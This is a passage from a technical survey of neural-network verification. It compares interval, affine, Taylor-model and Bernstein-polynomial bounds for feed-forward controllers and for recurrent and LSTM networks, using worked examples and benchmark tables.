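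They used the range of outputs from 1,000 random samples as a lower limit on the true widths. Most test inputs were points near a class boundary on a line between two images, and such blends may not resemble anything in the dataset. In another test, they set half the pixels of ten images to zero.

Doubletons and affine arithmetic gave nearly identical bounds, which were much tighter than IBP's. On the partly masked images, both came very close to the sampled range. One likely reason the two methods agree is that these networks are shallow. In the network for Digits, a doubleton re-boxes its errors at most four times, while a differential equation solver may do so thousands of times.

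On large networks, affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster than doubletons, and Krukowski and colleagues recommend it. They could not run doubletons on the larger convolutional networks, and even the small one took unacceptably long on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They give the running time of doubletons as proportional to n³, where n is the width of the largest hidden layer. Multiplying two full n × n matrices takes a million multiplications for n = 100 and a trillion for n = 10,000. Affine arithmetic can also take cubic time in fully connected layers, but it adds columns only for unstable neurons and can leave many of their entries at zero. An orthogonal frame generally has n full columns, however few neurons are unstable.

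The paper plots the widths on a logarithmic scale, where two curves can look identical while differing by several per cent. It also compares doubletons and affine arithmetic only with IBP, the loosest standard method. Tools based on linear bounds, such as Neurify and CROWN, were already available and also keep linear relations between neurons. The tests are therefore good evidence that doubletons and affine arithmetic improve on IBP, but they give no reason to prefer either to those tools.

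### Order reduction

Order reduction, which Müller and colleagues use to limit a zonotope's noise symbols, amounts to re-boxing the zonotope in a chosen frame.

Let the zonotope consist of the points c + Aε, where A has p rows and more than p columns, and each entry of ε lies in [−1, 1]. Choose any invertible p × p matrix B as the new frame. In that frame, the deviation from the centre has the coordinates B⁻¹Aε. Coordinate i cannot exceed vᵢ, the sum of the absolute values in row i of B⁻¹A, so

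v = |B⁻¹A| 1

where 1 is a vector of ones. Multiplying column i of B by vᵢ gives a matrix with only p columns, and the zonotope with the same centre and these columns contains the original. The factors must multiply the columns of B. Scaling its rows instead can produce a set that leaves out some of the original points.

Choosing the coordinate axes for B gives the interval hull, and choosing an orthogonal factor from QR gives Lohner's step. Another common choice is the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the columns of A are largest overall. These are the eigenvectors of AAᵀ. They fit the current shape of the zonotope but don't depend on how the next layer will combine its coordinates. For the four error symbols in the example network, AAᵀ is diagonal, so the principal components are the coordinate axes. Reduction then gives the second row of the table, which is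 the loosest after the next layer.

Reducing all the way to p columns is rarely necessary. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, encloses the states of a repeated computation in zonotopes of higher order, which have several times as many columns as dimensions. Raising the order makes the wrapping effect as small as desired but takes more memory and time. Neumaier considered this the most promising of the wrapping remedies available in 2002. A program can make the same trade-off for a network by keeping the symbols for the inputs and the largest errors and merging only those for the many small errors.

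## Taylor models for smooth activations

Affine forms describe only the first-order dependence of a value on the inputs, so the curved part of every activation function becomes a new independent error. A Taylor model also represents curvature, using a polynomial in the inputs and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Taylor models work best for smooth activations, such as tanh and the sigmoid, on narrow input ranges.

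### Arithmetic with a remainder

A Taylor model of order k for a function f on a box is a pair (p, I). Here p is a polynomial of degree at most k, and I is an interval, called the remainder, that contains f(x) − p(x) for every x in the box. An input x has the exact model (x, 0).

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, give the rules for combining models (p, I) and (q, J). B(p) stands for any interval that contains the range of p over the box:

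- The sum has the polynomial p + q and the remainder I + J.
- The product has the polynomial pq − r, where r collects all terms of pq with a degree above k. Its remainder is I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r).

For example, suppose x lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and a program squares the model 1 + x, which has remainder ±0.01. The polynomial part is 1 + 2x + x². At order 1, the program keeps 1 + 2x and moves the range of x², which is [0, 0.25], into the remainder. The terms containing the old remainders add ±0.0301, so the new remainder is [−0.0301, 0.2801]. At order 2, x² stays in the polynomial and the remainder is ±0.0301.

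To compose two functions, the program substitutes the inner model into the outer polynomial, using the rules for sums and products, and then adds the outer remainder. The outer model must be valid on the inner model's whole range, including the inner remainder.

### A residual connection with tanh

A skip connection around a tanh layer can produce the difference tanh(x) − x. For x in [−0.5, 0.5], the true range of this difference is about [−0.038, 0.038], but plain interval arithmetic gives about [−0.962, 0.962].

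The Taylor expansion of tanh begins x − x³/3. In a model of order 1, the polynomial is x, which the subtraction cancels. The largest second derivative on the interval is 0.727, so the error is at most 0.727 × 0.5²/2, or ±0.091. At order 3, the term −x³/3 contributes ±0.042. The largest fourth derivative is 4.09, so the remainder is at most 4.09 × 0.5⁴/24, or ±0.011.

| Method | Polynomial left after subtraction | Remainder | Bound |
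|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | | | ±0.962 |
| Order 1 | 0 | ±0.0909 | ±0.091 |
| Order 3 | −x³/3 | ±0.0106 | ±0.052 |
| Order 4 | −x³/3 | ±0.0042 | ±0.046 |
| Order 6, bounded term by term | −x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 | ±0.0004 | ±0.046 |
| Order 6, exact polynomial range | −x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 | ±0.0004 | ±0.038 |
| True range | | | ±0.038 |

(The expansion has no x⁴ term, so order 4 has the same polynomial as order 3 but permits a sharper error bound.)

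Order 6 improves the bound only if the program also bounds the polynomial well. The terms in x³ and x⁵ have opposite signs, but bounding them separately adds their ranges. This polynomial decreases over the whole interval, so its values at the endpoints give its exact range. Neumaier notes that, in general, a Taylor form replaces the original problem with one of bounding a polynomial, and the result is only as good as the method used to bound it.

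Taylor coefficients are also not always the best. An affine form that approximates tanh by the line through the curve's endpoints gives ±0.052, the same as the Taylor model of order 3.

### Carrying a model through a layer

For a layer of tanh or sigmoid neurons, Huang and colleagues' tool POLAR takes these steps:

1. Apply the weights and biases to the previous layer's models. The coefficients of each power of the inputs add up, so opposite contributions cancel.
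2. Compute an interval for each neuron's weighted sum from its model.
3. Approximate the activation function by a polynomial on that interval and bound the error.
4. Substitute the neuron's model into the polynomial, move terms above order k into the remainder, and add the error bound.

The fourth step can enlarge an error that the activation function would shrink. Suppose a weighted sum is z = x ± 0.01, with x in [−0.5, 0.5]. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the error of 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.01. But when we evaluate z − z³/3, the first term contributes 0.01 to the remainder and the second contributes 0.0026. These contributions partly cancel because they come from the same error, but interval remainders don't keep track of that dependence, so they add up to 0.0126.

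For the third step, POLAR can use a Taylor polynomial or a Bernstein polynomial. The Bernstein polynomial of order k for a function σ on [a, b] is

Σᵢ σ(a + (b − a)i/k) · C(k, i) · vⁱ(1 − v)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with v = (x − a)/(b − a)

where i runs from 0 to k and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. At each x, it is a weighted average of the function's values at k + 1 equally spaced points. It therefore needs no derivatives, and it converges to any continuous function as k grows.

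The Taylor series of tanh around zero diverges when |x| exceeds π/2, about 1.57, because tanh has poles at that distance from zero in the complex plane. At x = 2, the polynomials of order 1, 3 and 5 are wrong by about 1.0, 1.6 and 2.6, so raising the order makes the bound worse.

On short intervals, Taylor polynomials usually work better than Bernstein polynomials because their error bound is sharper. POLAR bounds a Bernstein polynomial's error on [a, b] by comparing it with the activation function at m sample points and adding L(b − a)/m, where L is the largest slope of the function. For tanh on an interval of width 1, the added term is still 0.001 with 1,000 samples, which is more than the entire remainder of the order-6 Taylor model.

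POLAR computes both versions and keeps the one with the smaller remainder after composition. A smaller error before composition does not guarantee a smaller one afterwards, because the activation polynomial's slope also multiplies the incoming remainder. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid. The one with the smaller initial error has the steeper slope and ends up with the larger remainder. (They give its final remainder as about ±0.047, against ±0.025 for the other. With the coefficients they print, the calculation gives about ±0.026, so the order is right but the difference is slight.)

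### Why remainders wrap

Contributions from the inputs cancel correctly in the polynomials, but the remainders of a layer's neurons form a box. Later affine layers widen this box as they would in IBP.

A higher-order Taylor model doesn't reduce the wrapping effect on the remainder. In a repeated linear step, all the higher-order coefficients are zero, so the remainder grows as fast as a box would if the program enclosed the result in a new box at every step. Neumaier notes that rounding errors alone are enough to start this growth.

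POLAR adapts symbolic remainders, a remedy from solvers for differential equations. It stores each layer's remainder box together with the product of the matrices that later layers apply to it. Each matrix combines a layer's weights with the linear coefficients of its activation polynomials. POLAR converts the result to an interval only when one is required, so each stored box behaves like a set of noise symbols in affine arithmetic.

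The method keeps only the linear effect of an old remainder in symbolic form. Terms that multiply the remainder by itself or by the polynomial still become intervals. The number of matrix products also grows quadratically with the number of layers.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. Its controller had three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, and the verifier had to follow 50 control steps. These are the remainder widths of one state variable at the end, with models of order 4:

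| Radius of the initial box | Taylor only | With Bernstein option | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.00047 | 0.000062 | 0.000062 |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Symbolic remainders account for nearly all the improvement in the first three rows. They also cut the running time at radius 0.2 from 761 to 403 seconds, because tighter sets make the later steps easier. The Bernstein option matters only for the largest box, where POLAR used it for about 3 per cent of the neurons and failed without it.

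### Shrink wrapping and preconditioning

Solvers based on Taylor models have two other ways to control the remainder. One is shrink wrapping, which enlarges the input box until the polynomial alone covers the remainder, then resets the remainder to zero. Take 2x + 0.1x² with remainder ±0.02 and x in [−1, 1]. Dividing 0.02 by the linear coefficient estimates the necessary increase in the input radius as 0.01. The curve is flatter near x = −1, so the radius must actually increase by about 0.0112. The polynomial on [−1.0112, 1.0112] then covers every value of the original model.

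In several dimensions, shrink wrapping multiplies the remainder box by the inverse of the matrix of linear coefficients. Neumaier describes it as a nonlinear version of the parallelepiped method, and it has the same weakness when the matrix is nearly singular. After the first use, the model loses its dependence on the original inputs because the enlarged variables no longer represent them.

Preconditioning keeps that dependence by writing the set as c + Qs, where Q is a frame and s has its own Taylor model in the original inputs. At each step, the program chooses a new frame, such as an orthogonal one, and carries the remainder of s into it as it would a tilted box.

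These methods were first applied to neural networks through a connection between activation functions and differential equations. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018) uses the fact that the sigmoid σ solves a quadratic differential equation. For a fixed weighted sum z, the function g(t) = σ(tz) starts at 1/2 when t = 0 and reaches σ(z) when t = 1, and its derivative is z·g(1 − g). A verifier for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches can therefore treat the network as part of the system that the network controls. Huang and colleagues report that the approach worked only for very small networks.

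Its 2021 successor, Verisig 2.0, propagates Taylor models directly through the layers, with preconditioning and shrink wrapping. Shrink wrapping applies less naturally to a network layer than to a time step because it needs to invert the matrix of linear coefficients. A layer of 64 neurons with six inputs has a 64 × 6 matrix, which has no inverse, so the program has to introduce more variables first. Huang and colleagues found that even with both techniques, composition often remained a major source of overestimation.

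### How much Taylor models gain

The remainder in a Taylor model still wraps, and tests in global optimization suggested that Taylor models barely delay the exponential growth of work with dimension. Neumaier therefore rejects two strong claims from the group of Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino, who popularized the models. He reports that Berz wrote of a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect", and that a paper from the same group offered the models as a cure for the exponential growth.

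Neumaier nevertheless accepts that the group obtained results that earlier interval methods could not. Their program COSY followed an asteroid for ten years in a detailed model of the solar system, while Lohner's AWA covered only one year of a much simpler problem. When Makino later tuned both programs for a comparison, COSY's overestimation per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller than AWA's, but COSY took about 60 times as long. Neumaier attributes COSY's success to shrink wrapping and to Taylor models' ability to represent curved sets, which AWA has to enclose in parallelepipeds.

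The asteroid problem also suits shrink wrapping, because nearby trajectories neither separate nor converge quickly. Neumaier conjectures that the method works for such systems and for strongly damped ones, but he does not expect it to work for systems that preserve volume and are locally unstable.

For a single expression, the gain depends mainly on cancellation and on how quickly the Taylor coefficients shrink. Neumaier's examples make this clear. The table gives the radii of the computed ranges for x in [−0.1, 0.1]:

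| Expression | True | Plain intervals | Centred form | Taylor form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.040 | 0.0002 (order 3) |
| 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) | 0.076 | 0.126 | 0.087 | 0.080 (high order) |
| 1/(1 + x + 100x²) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.11 | worse as the order rises |

The first expression is always zero, and the Taylor form cancels everything except its small remainder. The second has little to cancel, so a centred form is nearly as good and takes less computation. The third has complex poles at distance 0.1 from the origin, so its Taylor series diverges at the ends of the interval.

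The residual connection with tanh resembles the first expression as long as the inputs stay well within 1.57 of zero. For other layers, Neumaier advises computing a bound on the centred form's excess width, raising the order by one if the excess is too large, and stopping when the improvement falls below a factor of about two.

### ReLU and Bernstein polynomials

Taylor expansion fails for an unstable ReLU at every order. On the input interval [l, u], expanding around a positive point gives the polynomial z, which is wrong by |l| at the lower end, and expanding around a negative point gives 0, which is wrong by u at the upper end. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so it cannot be expanded there. Raising the order does not change these polynomials, because the second and higher derivatives are zero at every other point.

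A Bernstein polynomial p can bend gradually across the kink. Since the ReLU is convex, p is never below it, and the gap is largest at z = 0. The ReLU therefore lies between p(z) − p(0) and p(z). POLAR shifts the polynomial down by p(0)/2 and uses ±p(0)/2 as the remainder. At order 1, p is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the result is exactly DeepZ's step.

In the example network, both weighted sums lie in [−2, 2]. The Bernstein polynomial of order 2 is (z + 2)²/8, which equals 1/2 at the kink. Adding the two upper bounds gives

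y1 ≤ 1 + x1 + (x1² + x2²)/4 ≤ 2.5

The true maximum is 2, and any method that combines linear constraints on each ReLU separately gives at least 3. The quadratic bound improves on this because it touches the ReLU only at the ends of the interval and lies below the straight line between them. The quadratic model's lower limit for y1 is −0.75, which is looser than IBP's 0. For y2, the quadratic model gives the exact range, [−2, 2].

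Raising the order further tightens the bound only slowly. In this network the upper limit for y1 is 2 + p(0), which is 2.375 at order 4 and about 2.2 at order 16. On a symmetric interval, p(0) shrinks roughly like 1/√k for order k, so halving the error takes about four times the order.

*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi and Yamamoto, 2022) bounds every neuron with a lower and an upper Bernstein polynomial, much as Neurify does with two linear functions. It compares the area between each method's bounds on a ReLU over [−6, 10], reporting 37.5 for order 2, 28.1 for order 3 and 16.9 for order 8, against 80 for both a triangle and a zonotope. The advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because DeepZ's parallelogram on this interval has an area of 60, the best choice of one lower and one upper line gives 48, and the smallest triangle, which needs two lower lines, gives 30.

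Bernstein polynomials also make it easy to bound a polynomial's range. Any polynomial can be written as a weighted sum of the Bernstein terms of order k, C(k, i)·vⁱ(1 − v)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, and its values lie between the smallest and largest coefficients. For x² − x on [0, 1], the coefficients at order 2 are 0, −1/2 and 0, which gives [−1/2, 0]. Plain evaluation gives [−1, 1], and the true range is [−1/4, 0]. Using order 3 tightens the Bernstein bound to [−1/3, 0].

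### The number of terms

A polynomial of degree k in n inputs can have C(n + k, k) coefficients, and a Taylor model may need all of them for every neuron:

| Inputs | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 28 | 84 | 210 |
| 12 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |
| 784 | 308,505 | 81 million | 16 billion |

Taylor models are therefore practical for controllers with a dozen inputs but not for image classifiers that take every pixel as a separate input.

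BERN-NN does not truncate its polynomials after each layer, so they grow faster. With a ReLU approximation of order L, the degree in each input is L after one hidden layer, L² after two and L³ after three. For six inputs and L = 2, each polynomial has 5⁶ = 15,625 coefficients after two hidden layers and 9⁶ = 531,441 after three. BERN-NN can replace the polynomials with linear ones every few layers, which limits the growth but reduces precision somewhat.

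Fatnassi and Yamamoto ran the calculations on a graphics processor. For networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the running time rose slowly up to about seven inputs and much faster after that. They report processing networks of more than 1,000 neurons in under two minutes. For actual controllers, they report sets about half the size of those from alpha-CROWN, which optimizes the slopes of linear bounds. They measure size as the volume between the lower and upper polynomials, which does not directly give the width of the final output interval.

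### Tests on neural network controllers

Most tests of these tools ask whether a controlled system reaches a target region from every state in an initial box. Huang and colleagues compared POLAR with Verisig 2.0 and with ReachNN*, the accelerated version of ReachNN. ReachNN fits one Bernstein polynomial to the whole network by sampling its inputs, so it avoids errors that build up from layer to layer. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs, however. The times are in seconds:

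| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | POLAR | ReachNN* | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1, sigmoid | 2 | 2 × 20 | 23 | 73 | 70 |
| Benchmark 5, tanh | 3 | 3 × 100 | 31 | no proof | 265 |
| Benchmark 6, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 30 | 13,350 | 121 |
| Cruise control, tanh | 6 | 3 × 20 | 312 | no proof | 5,045 |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 6 | 3 × 64 | 194 | not applicable | no proof |
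| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 12 | 3 × 64 | 1,271 | not applicable | no proof |

Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for three control steps on the quadrotor. At the fourth step, the remainders of the controller's outputs had reached 10¹⁵.

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) added parallel processing and repeated the comparison with more tools. With 12 threads, POLAR-Express verified the quadrotor in 529 seconds, and no other tool produced a sound proof. On small problems, POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 computed almost the same sets and differed mainly in speed.

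Times from the two papers are not directly comparable. For networks without ReLUs, the single-threaded version of POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR, yet it takes under 5 seconds on the cruise control problem, compared with 312 seconds in the earlier paper. Different settings or a different version of the problem must account for most of the difference.

Some recent work designs networks to suit polynomial bounds. BernBRS, by Albool and Shoukry, handles networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, so the polynomials' coefficients bound each neuron's output without an approximation step. When a neuron's input interval narrows, the program recomputes the coefficients for the smaller interval and usually gets a tighter range. To apply the method to part of a transformer, Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network to imitate that part. The guarantee covers only the Bernstein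 network, and they tested its agreement with the original by experiment.

Other researchers still choose linear bounds when they need to compute bounds many times. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, describe Taylor models as tighter but more computationally demanding. They use linear bounds from CROWN in the training loop, and trained and verified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under ten minutes, excluding compilation time.

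## Interval bounds in recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to update a hidden state, a vector that summarizes the elements so far. For computing bounds, it acts as a deep network with one layer per time step, so excess width compounds over the sequence. Because the weights repeat, the eigenvalues of one matrix largely determine how fast the excess width grows.

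### Powers of one matrix

The simplest recurrent network is linear:

x_t = A·x_(t−1) + B·u_t

Here x_t is the state after step t, and u_t is the input at that step. Substituting the equation into itself (unrolling it) gives

x_t = A^t·x_0 + B·u_t + AB·u_(t−1) + ... + A^(t−1)B·u_1

Suppose x_0 lies in a box of radius r, and every entry of every input can vary by d in either direction. The exact radius of x_t is then

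|A^t|·r + d·(|B| + |AB| + ... + |A^(t−1)B|)·1

where the final 1 is a vector of ones. IBP puts a new box around the state after every step, so its radius follows w_t = |A|·w_(t−1) + d·|B|·1, which adds up to

|A|^t·r + d·(|B| + |A||B| + ... + |A|^(t−1)|B|)·1

As with two affine layers, IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, and here it does so at every step.

Let A rotate the state by 45 degrees and shrink it to 0.8 times its length. Every entry of |A| is 0.8/√2, or 0.566, so each step multiplies the radius of a square box by 1.131. The table gives the radius of each coordinate in two cases. In the first, the starting box has radius 1 and the inputs are known exactly. In the second, the starting point is known exactly, B is the identity matrix, and every input has an error of up to d.

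| Steps | Starting box, IBP | Starting box, true | Input errors, IBP | Input errors, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 | d | d |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.107 | 18.5d | 5.28d |
| 50 | 479 | 0.000014 | 3,640d | 5.92d |

The starting point eventually has almost no effect on the true set. The effects of old input errors also fade, so their total never exceeds 5.93d. IBP's bounds diverge in both cases.

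### Three stability conditions

Three different numbers describe the long-run behaviour of such a recurrence:

- If ρ(A) is below 1, the true set stays bounded.
- If ρ(|A|) is below 1, the IBP box stays bounded.
- If the largest absolute row sum of A is below 1, both stay bounded.

Since ρ(A) ≤ ρ(|A|) ≤ the largest absolute row sum of A, a largest row sum below 1 implies that ρ(A) and ρ(|A|) are also below 1. When B is the identity and every input has an error, the conditions on ρ(A) and ρ(|A|) are also necessary. The row-sum condition is only sufficient.

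The rotation has a ρ(A) of 0.8 but a ρ(|A|) of 1.131, so only the box diverges. The largest row sum can also be much larger than ρ(|A|). For the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), the largest row sum is 2.5, but ρ(A) and ρ(|A|) are both 0.5. If both coordinates start with radius 1, the first coordinate's radius rises to 2.5 after one step and then falls to 0.04 after ten. With input errors of d at each step, the two radii approach 10d and 2d. These bounds are exact because the matrix has no negative entries.

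The row sum also depends on the units of the state. Measuring the second coordinate in units one tenth as large changes the entry 2 to 0.2 and lowers the largest row sum to 0.7, although the boxes still describe the same set. A row sum above 1 is therefore a reason to compute ρ(|A|), which does not change with the units.

Any pair of complex eigenvalues acts like a rotation with scaling in suitable coordinates, so recurrences that oscillate often have this problem. For a 45-degree rotation, the box stays bounded only if the scaling factor is below 0.707. Bounding the two coordinates together with a disc avoids the problem, because rotating a disc about its centre leaves it unchanged. In the example, the input error at each step fits in a disc of radius √2·d, and the total radius approaches √2·d/(1 − 0.8) = 7.07d, about 19 per cent above the true value.

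### A claim about linear classifiers

Thapliyal (2026), in the preprint *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applies the linear recurrence to a classifier that reads online comments word by word and flags toxic ones. Thapliyal gives the correct recurrence for the IBP radius, but draws two conclusions that do not follow from it: that iterated boxes are exact because the system is linear, and that certification becomes impossible once the largest row sum of A reaches 1.

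Linearity makes each step exact only for the box that enters it. For the whole sequence to be exact, |AᵏB| must also equal |A|ᵏ|B| for every power k, meaning that no paths cancel. This holds if A and B have no negative entries, or if A is a real diagonal matrix, so that each state coordinate evolves separately, but it does not hold for the rotation.

Even with a diagonal A, the output interval can be too wide. Suppose two state coordinates shrink by factors of 0.9 and 0.8 per step, receive the same input with radius d at each step, and enter the output with weights 1 and −1. Over a long sequence, the coordinates' radii approach 10d and 5d. IBP computes these radii exactly, but it adds them to give an output radius that approaches 15d. The true output radius approaches 5d because each input's contributions through the two coordinates partly cancel.

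The rotation contradicts the second conclusion. It has a row sum of 1.131 but still has a small true range, so a classifier built on it can be provably robust for sequences of any length. Thapliyal's own results also contradict this conclusion. For perturbations of 10⁻⁴ over 64 steps, IBP certified 59.2 per cent of comments for a classifier with a row sum of 0.999, and 41.0 per cent for one with a row sum of 1.091. At ten times the perturbation, the figures were 25.7 and 0.3 per cent. A smaller row sum clearly helped, but certification was still possible with a row sum above 1.

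For a sequence of fixed length, nothing abrupt happens at 1. Over 64 steps, the row-sum bound adds up to 62 times the error of a single step if the row sum is 0.999, 64 times if it is 1, and 66 times if it is 1.001. At 1.091 the factor is about 2,900, but this is only an upper limit on the box, and the certified fractions suggest that the real boxes were much smaller. At 10⁻⁴, the classifier with the larger row sum did about as well as the other classifier at a perturbation two to five times as large. Unless their decision margins differ greatly, its boxes were wider by a similar factor, while the row-sum bounds differ by a factor of about 47. (The preprint is inconsistent about the effect of length. One passage reports that this classifier certifies nothing at 32 steps, and another that it certifies 42.1 per cent at 64.)

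A program can compute the exact output radius of a linear classifier without iterating boxes. If the output is C·x_t, the program starts with the row of weights C, multiplies it repeatedly by A, and adds up the absolute values of the entries of CAᵏB. For Thapliyal's classifier, which has eight state coordinates and 32 inputs per step, this takes about 20,000 multiplications for 64 steps. The radius depends on the length of the sequence but not on the words, so it only has to be computed once for all comments of the same length. A comment is robust if its score is further from zero than this radius.

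### States with ReLU or tanh

Most recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function φ at every step:

x_t = φ(W·x_(t−1) + U·u_t + b)

The slopes of ReLU and tanh lie between 0 and 1, so the IBP radius grows no faster than in the linear recurrence with |W|. If ρ(|W|) is below 1, the box and the true set therefore stay bounded. A value of ρ(W) below 1 keeps the true set bounded in a linear network, but not always in a ReLU network. For example, the matrix with rows (1.2, 1.2) and (−1.2, −1.2) squares to zero, so in a linear network with these weights the starting state has no effect after two steps. With ReLUs, the state (1, 0) becomes (1.2, 0), then (1.44, 0), and keeps growing by 20 per cent per step, because the second neuron is always inactive and cannot cancel the first.

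With tanh, the box cannot diverge, because every output lies between −1 and 1, but it can stay wide however small the original uncertainty was. For example, if tanh is applied after each step of the rotation and there are no inputs, the true state loses at least 20 per cent of its length at every step and approaches zero. The IBP radius, however, follows w_t = tanh(1.131·w_(t−1)), which settles at about 0.56 from any positive starting value.

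In larger networks the bounds get stuck close to [−1, 1], often within a few steps. For a random orthogonal matrix of size 64, scaled by 0.9, each absolute row sum is about 5.75. A starting box of radius 0.001 around zero reaches a radius of 0.9998 after five steps, although the true set shrinks. Halving the input perturbation is a simple test for this failure. If the final intervals hardly change, they mostly reflect the limits of tanh and contain little information about the network.

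### Gates that multiply related values

Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, keep information over many steps in a second vector, the cell state c. At each step, the network computes a forget gate f, an input gate i and an output gate o, all between 0 and 1, and a candidate value g between −1 and 1. It then updates the cell state and the hidden state h, entry by entry:

- c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t
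- h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

The gates and the candidate depend on the same input and previous hidden state, but interval multiplication treats its factors as independent. Suppose x in [−1.2, 1.2] feeds both i = σ(x) and g = tanh(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Interval arithmetic bounds their product by [−0.64, 0.64]. The true range is about [−0.21, 0.64], because g is strongly negative only when i is small.

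*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows why this loss matters with a small example. A single LSTM step has one input in [−1.2, 1.2] and two hidden values, h1 and h2, and the task is to prove that h2 is always larger than h1. The true difference h2 − h1 is at least 0.10, but IBP gives a lower bound of −0.30. Linear bounds chosen separately for each product raise the lower bound to −0.11. Combinations of several bounds, chosen to maximize the final difference, raise it to 0.01, which completes the proof.

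An LSTM's hidden state h stays between −1 and 1, so its intervals can saturate as they do in a tanh network. The cell state has no fixed limit, but its magnitude can increase by at most 1 per step.

### Unrolling and invariants

The most direct way to verify a recurrent network is to unroll it into a feed-forward network with one copy per time step. Every method for feed-forward networks then applies, but the unrolled network grows with the length of the sequence, and the time for exact verification can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

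*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids making a copy of the network for each time step by bounding each stored value by a function of time. The method treats the stored values as ordinary inputs to a single copy of the network and adds an input for the time t. A feed-forward verifier then checks that if the bounds hold at one step, they also hold at the next, which makes them an invariant. It also checks that the desired property follows from the bounds.

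In one example, a neuron receives inputs x in [−3, 3], computes ReLU(memory + x), and stores the result as its new memory. The memory starts at 0 and grows by at most 3 per step, so the invariant memory ≤ 3(t − 1) holds before every step t. During the first five steps, the output is therefore at most 12 + 3 = 15, which proves that it cannot reach 16.

Jacoby and colleagues report that their method was orders of magnitude faster than the state of the art on speaker-recognition networks. The method's weakness is that it bounds each stored value separately, so the bounds form a box. For the rotation with input errors, a box can be an invariant only if each step multiplies its radius by at least 1.131 and then adds the new error. A bound linear in time, like the one in the example, can meet this condition for at most eight steps, although the true radius always stays below 5.93d.

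### Linear bounds through time

*POPQORN*, by Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), was the first method to give guaranteed robustness bounds for LSTMs and similar networks. It extends CROWN's back-substitution to recurrent networks by continuing it backwards through the time steps, so it would find the exact range of a linear recurrence.

In an LSTM, products such as σ(x)·tanh(y) depend on two variables, so bounding them requires a plane above and a plane below a curved surface. POPQORN finds each plane by a slow numerical search. Cert-RNN (2021) instead used ideas from the zonotope verifier DeepZ, with tangent lines for sigmoid and tanh and a case analysis for the products. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen et al., 2025) reports that Cert-RNN gave better results than POPQORN.

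Ryou and colleagues built a faster verifier called Prover. To find a lower plane, it samples points on the surface and solves a small linear program for the plane that lies below all of them and as close to them as possible. The surface may still dip below the plane between samples, so Prover uses the derivatives to compute the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount. An optional refinement step computes five candidate planes for each bound and uses gradient descent to find the weighted average that best proves the property.

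One comparison tested *POPQORN* and Prover on an LSTM with 32 hidden units that reads a handwritten digit as seven slices, called frames. For perturbations of the first frame, *POPQORN* took 2,160 seconds per image, Prover 65 seconds, and Prover with refinement 348 seconds. Both versions of Prover certified larger perturbations than *POPQORN* in every frame. All three methods certified smaller perturbations in early frames than in late ones, because errors from early frames pass through more steps. The comparison used only ten images.

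Prover was also the first verifier to handle realistic speech classifiers, which use squares and logarithms to convert a recording into frequency intensities before passing it to the network. On recordings of spoken digits, with an average of 14.7 frames, Prover without refinement certified 86 per cent at a perturbation level of −90 decibels and 70 per cent at the louder level of −80. These figures fell to 61 and 20 per cent when Ryou and colleagues used plain intervals for the squares and logarithms, so a verifier can lose much of its precision before it reaches the recurrent network.

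Star sets can also track the hidden state. A star set is like a zonotope whose noise symbols must also satisfy linear constraints, so it can describe the separate pieces that a ReLU creates. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) describe star sets as a response to the poor scaling of unrolling and the accumulated errors of invariants. A later version with sparse star sets scales further.

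### Newer verifiers and longer sequences

Lin and colleagues choose the planes for LSTM products differently. Their verifier, DeepPrism, minimizes a weighted sum of the gap between the upper and lower planes at the centre and the steepness of both planes. They compared it with Prover and RNN-Guard, a 2023 method based on a variant of zonotopes. The table combines their results with those of Ryou and colleagues. All the networks are LSTMs with one layer of 32 units that read handwritten digits, and every pixel can change by up to the stated amount:

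| Study and verifier | Perturbation | Certified, 4 frames (%) | Certified, 7 frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryou and colleagues, Prover | 0.01 | 89 | 56 |
| Ryou and colleagues, Prover with refinement | 0.01 | 91 | 63 |
| Lin and colleagues, RNN-Guard | 0.012 | 40 | 7 |
| Lin and colleagues, Prover without refinement | 0.012 | 45 | 14 |
| Lin and colleagues, DeepPrism | 0.012 | 83 | 53 |

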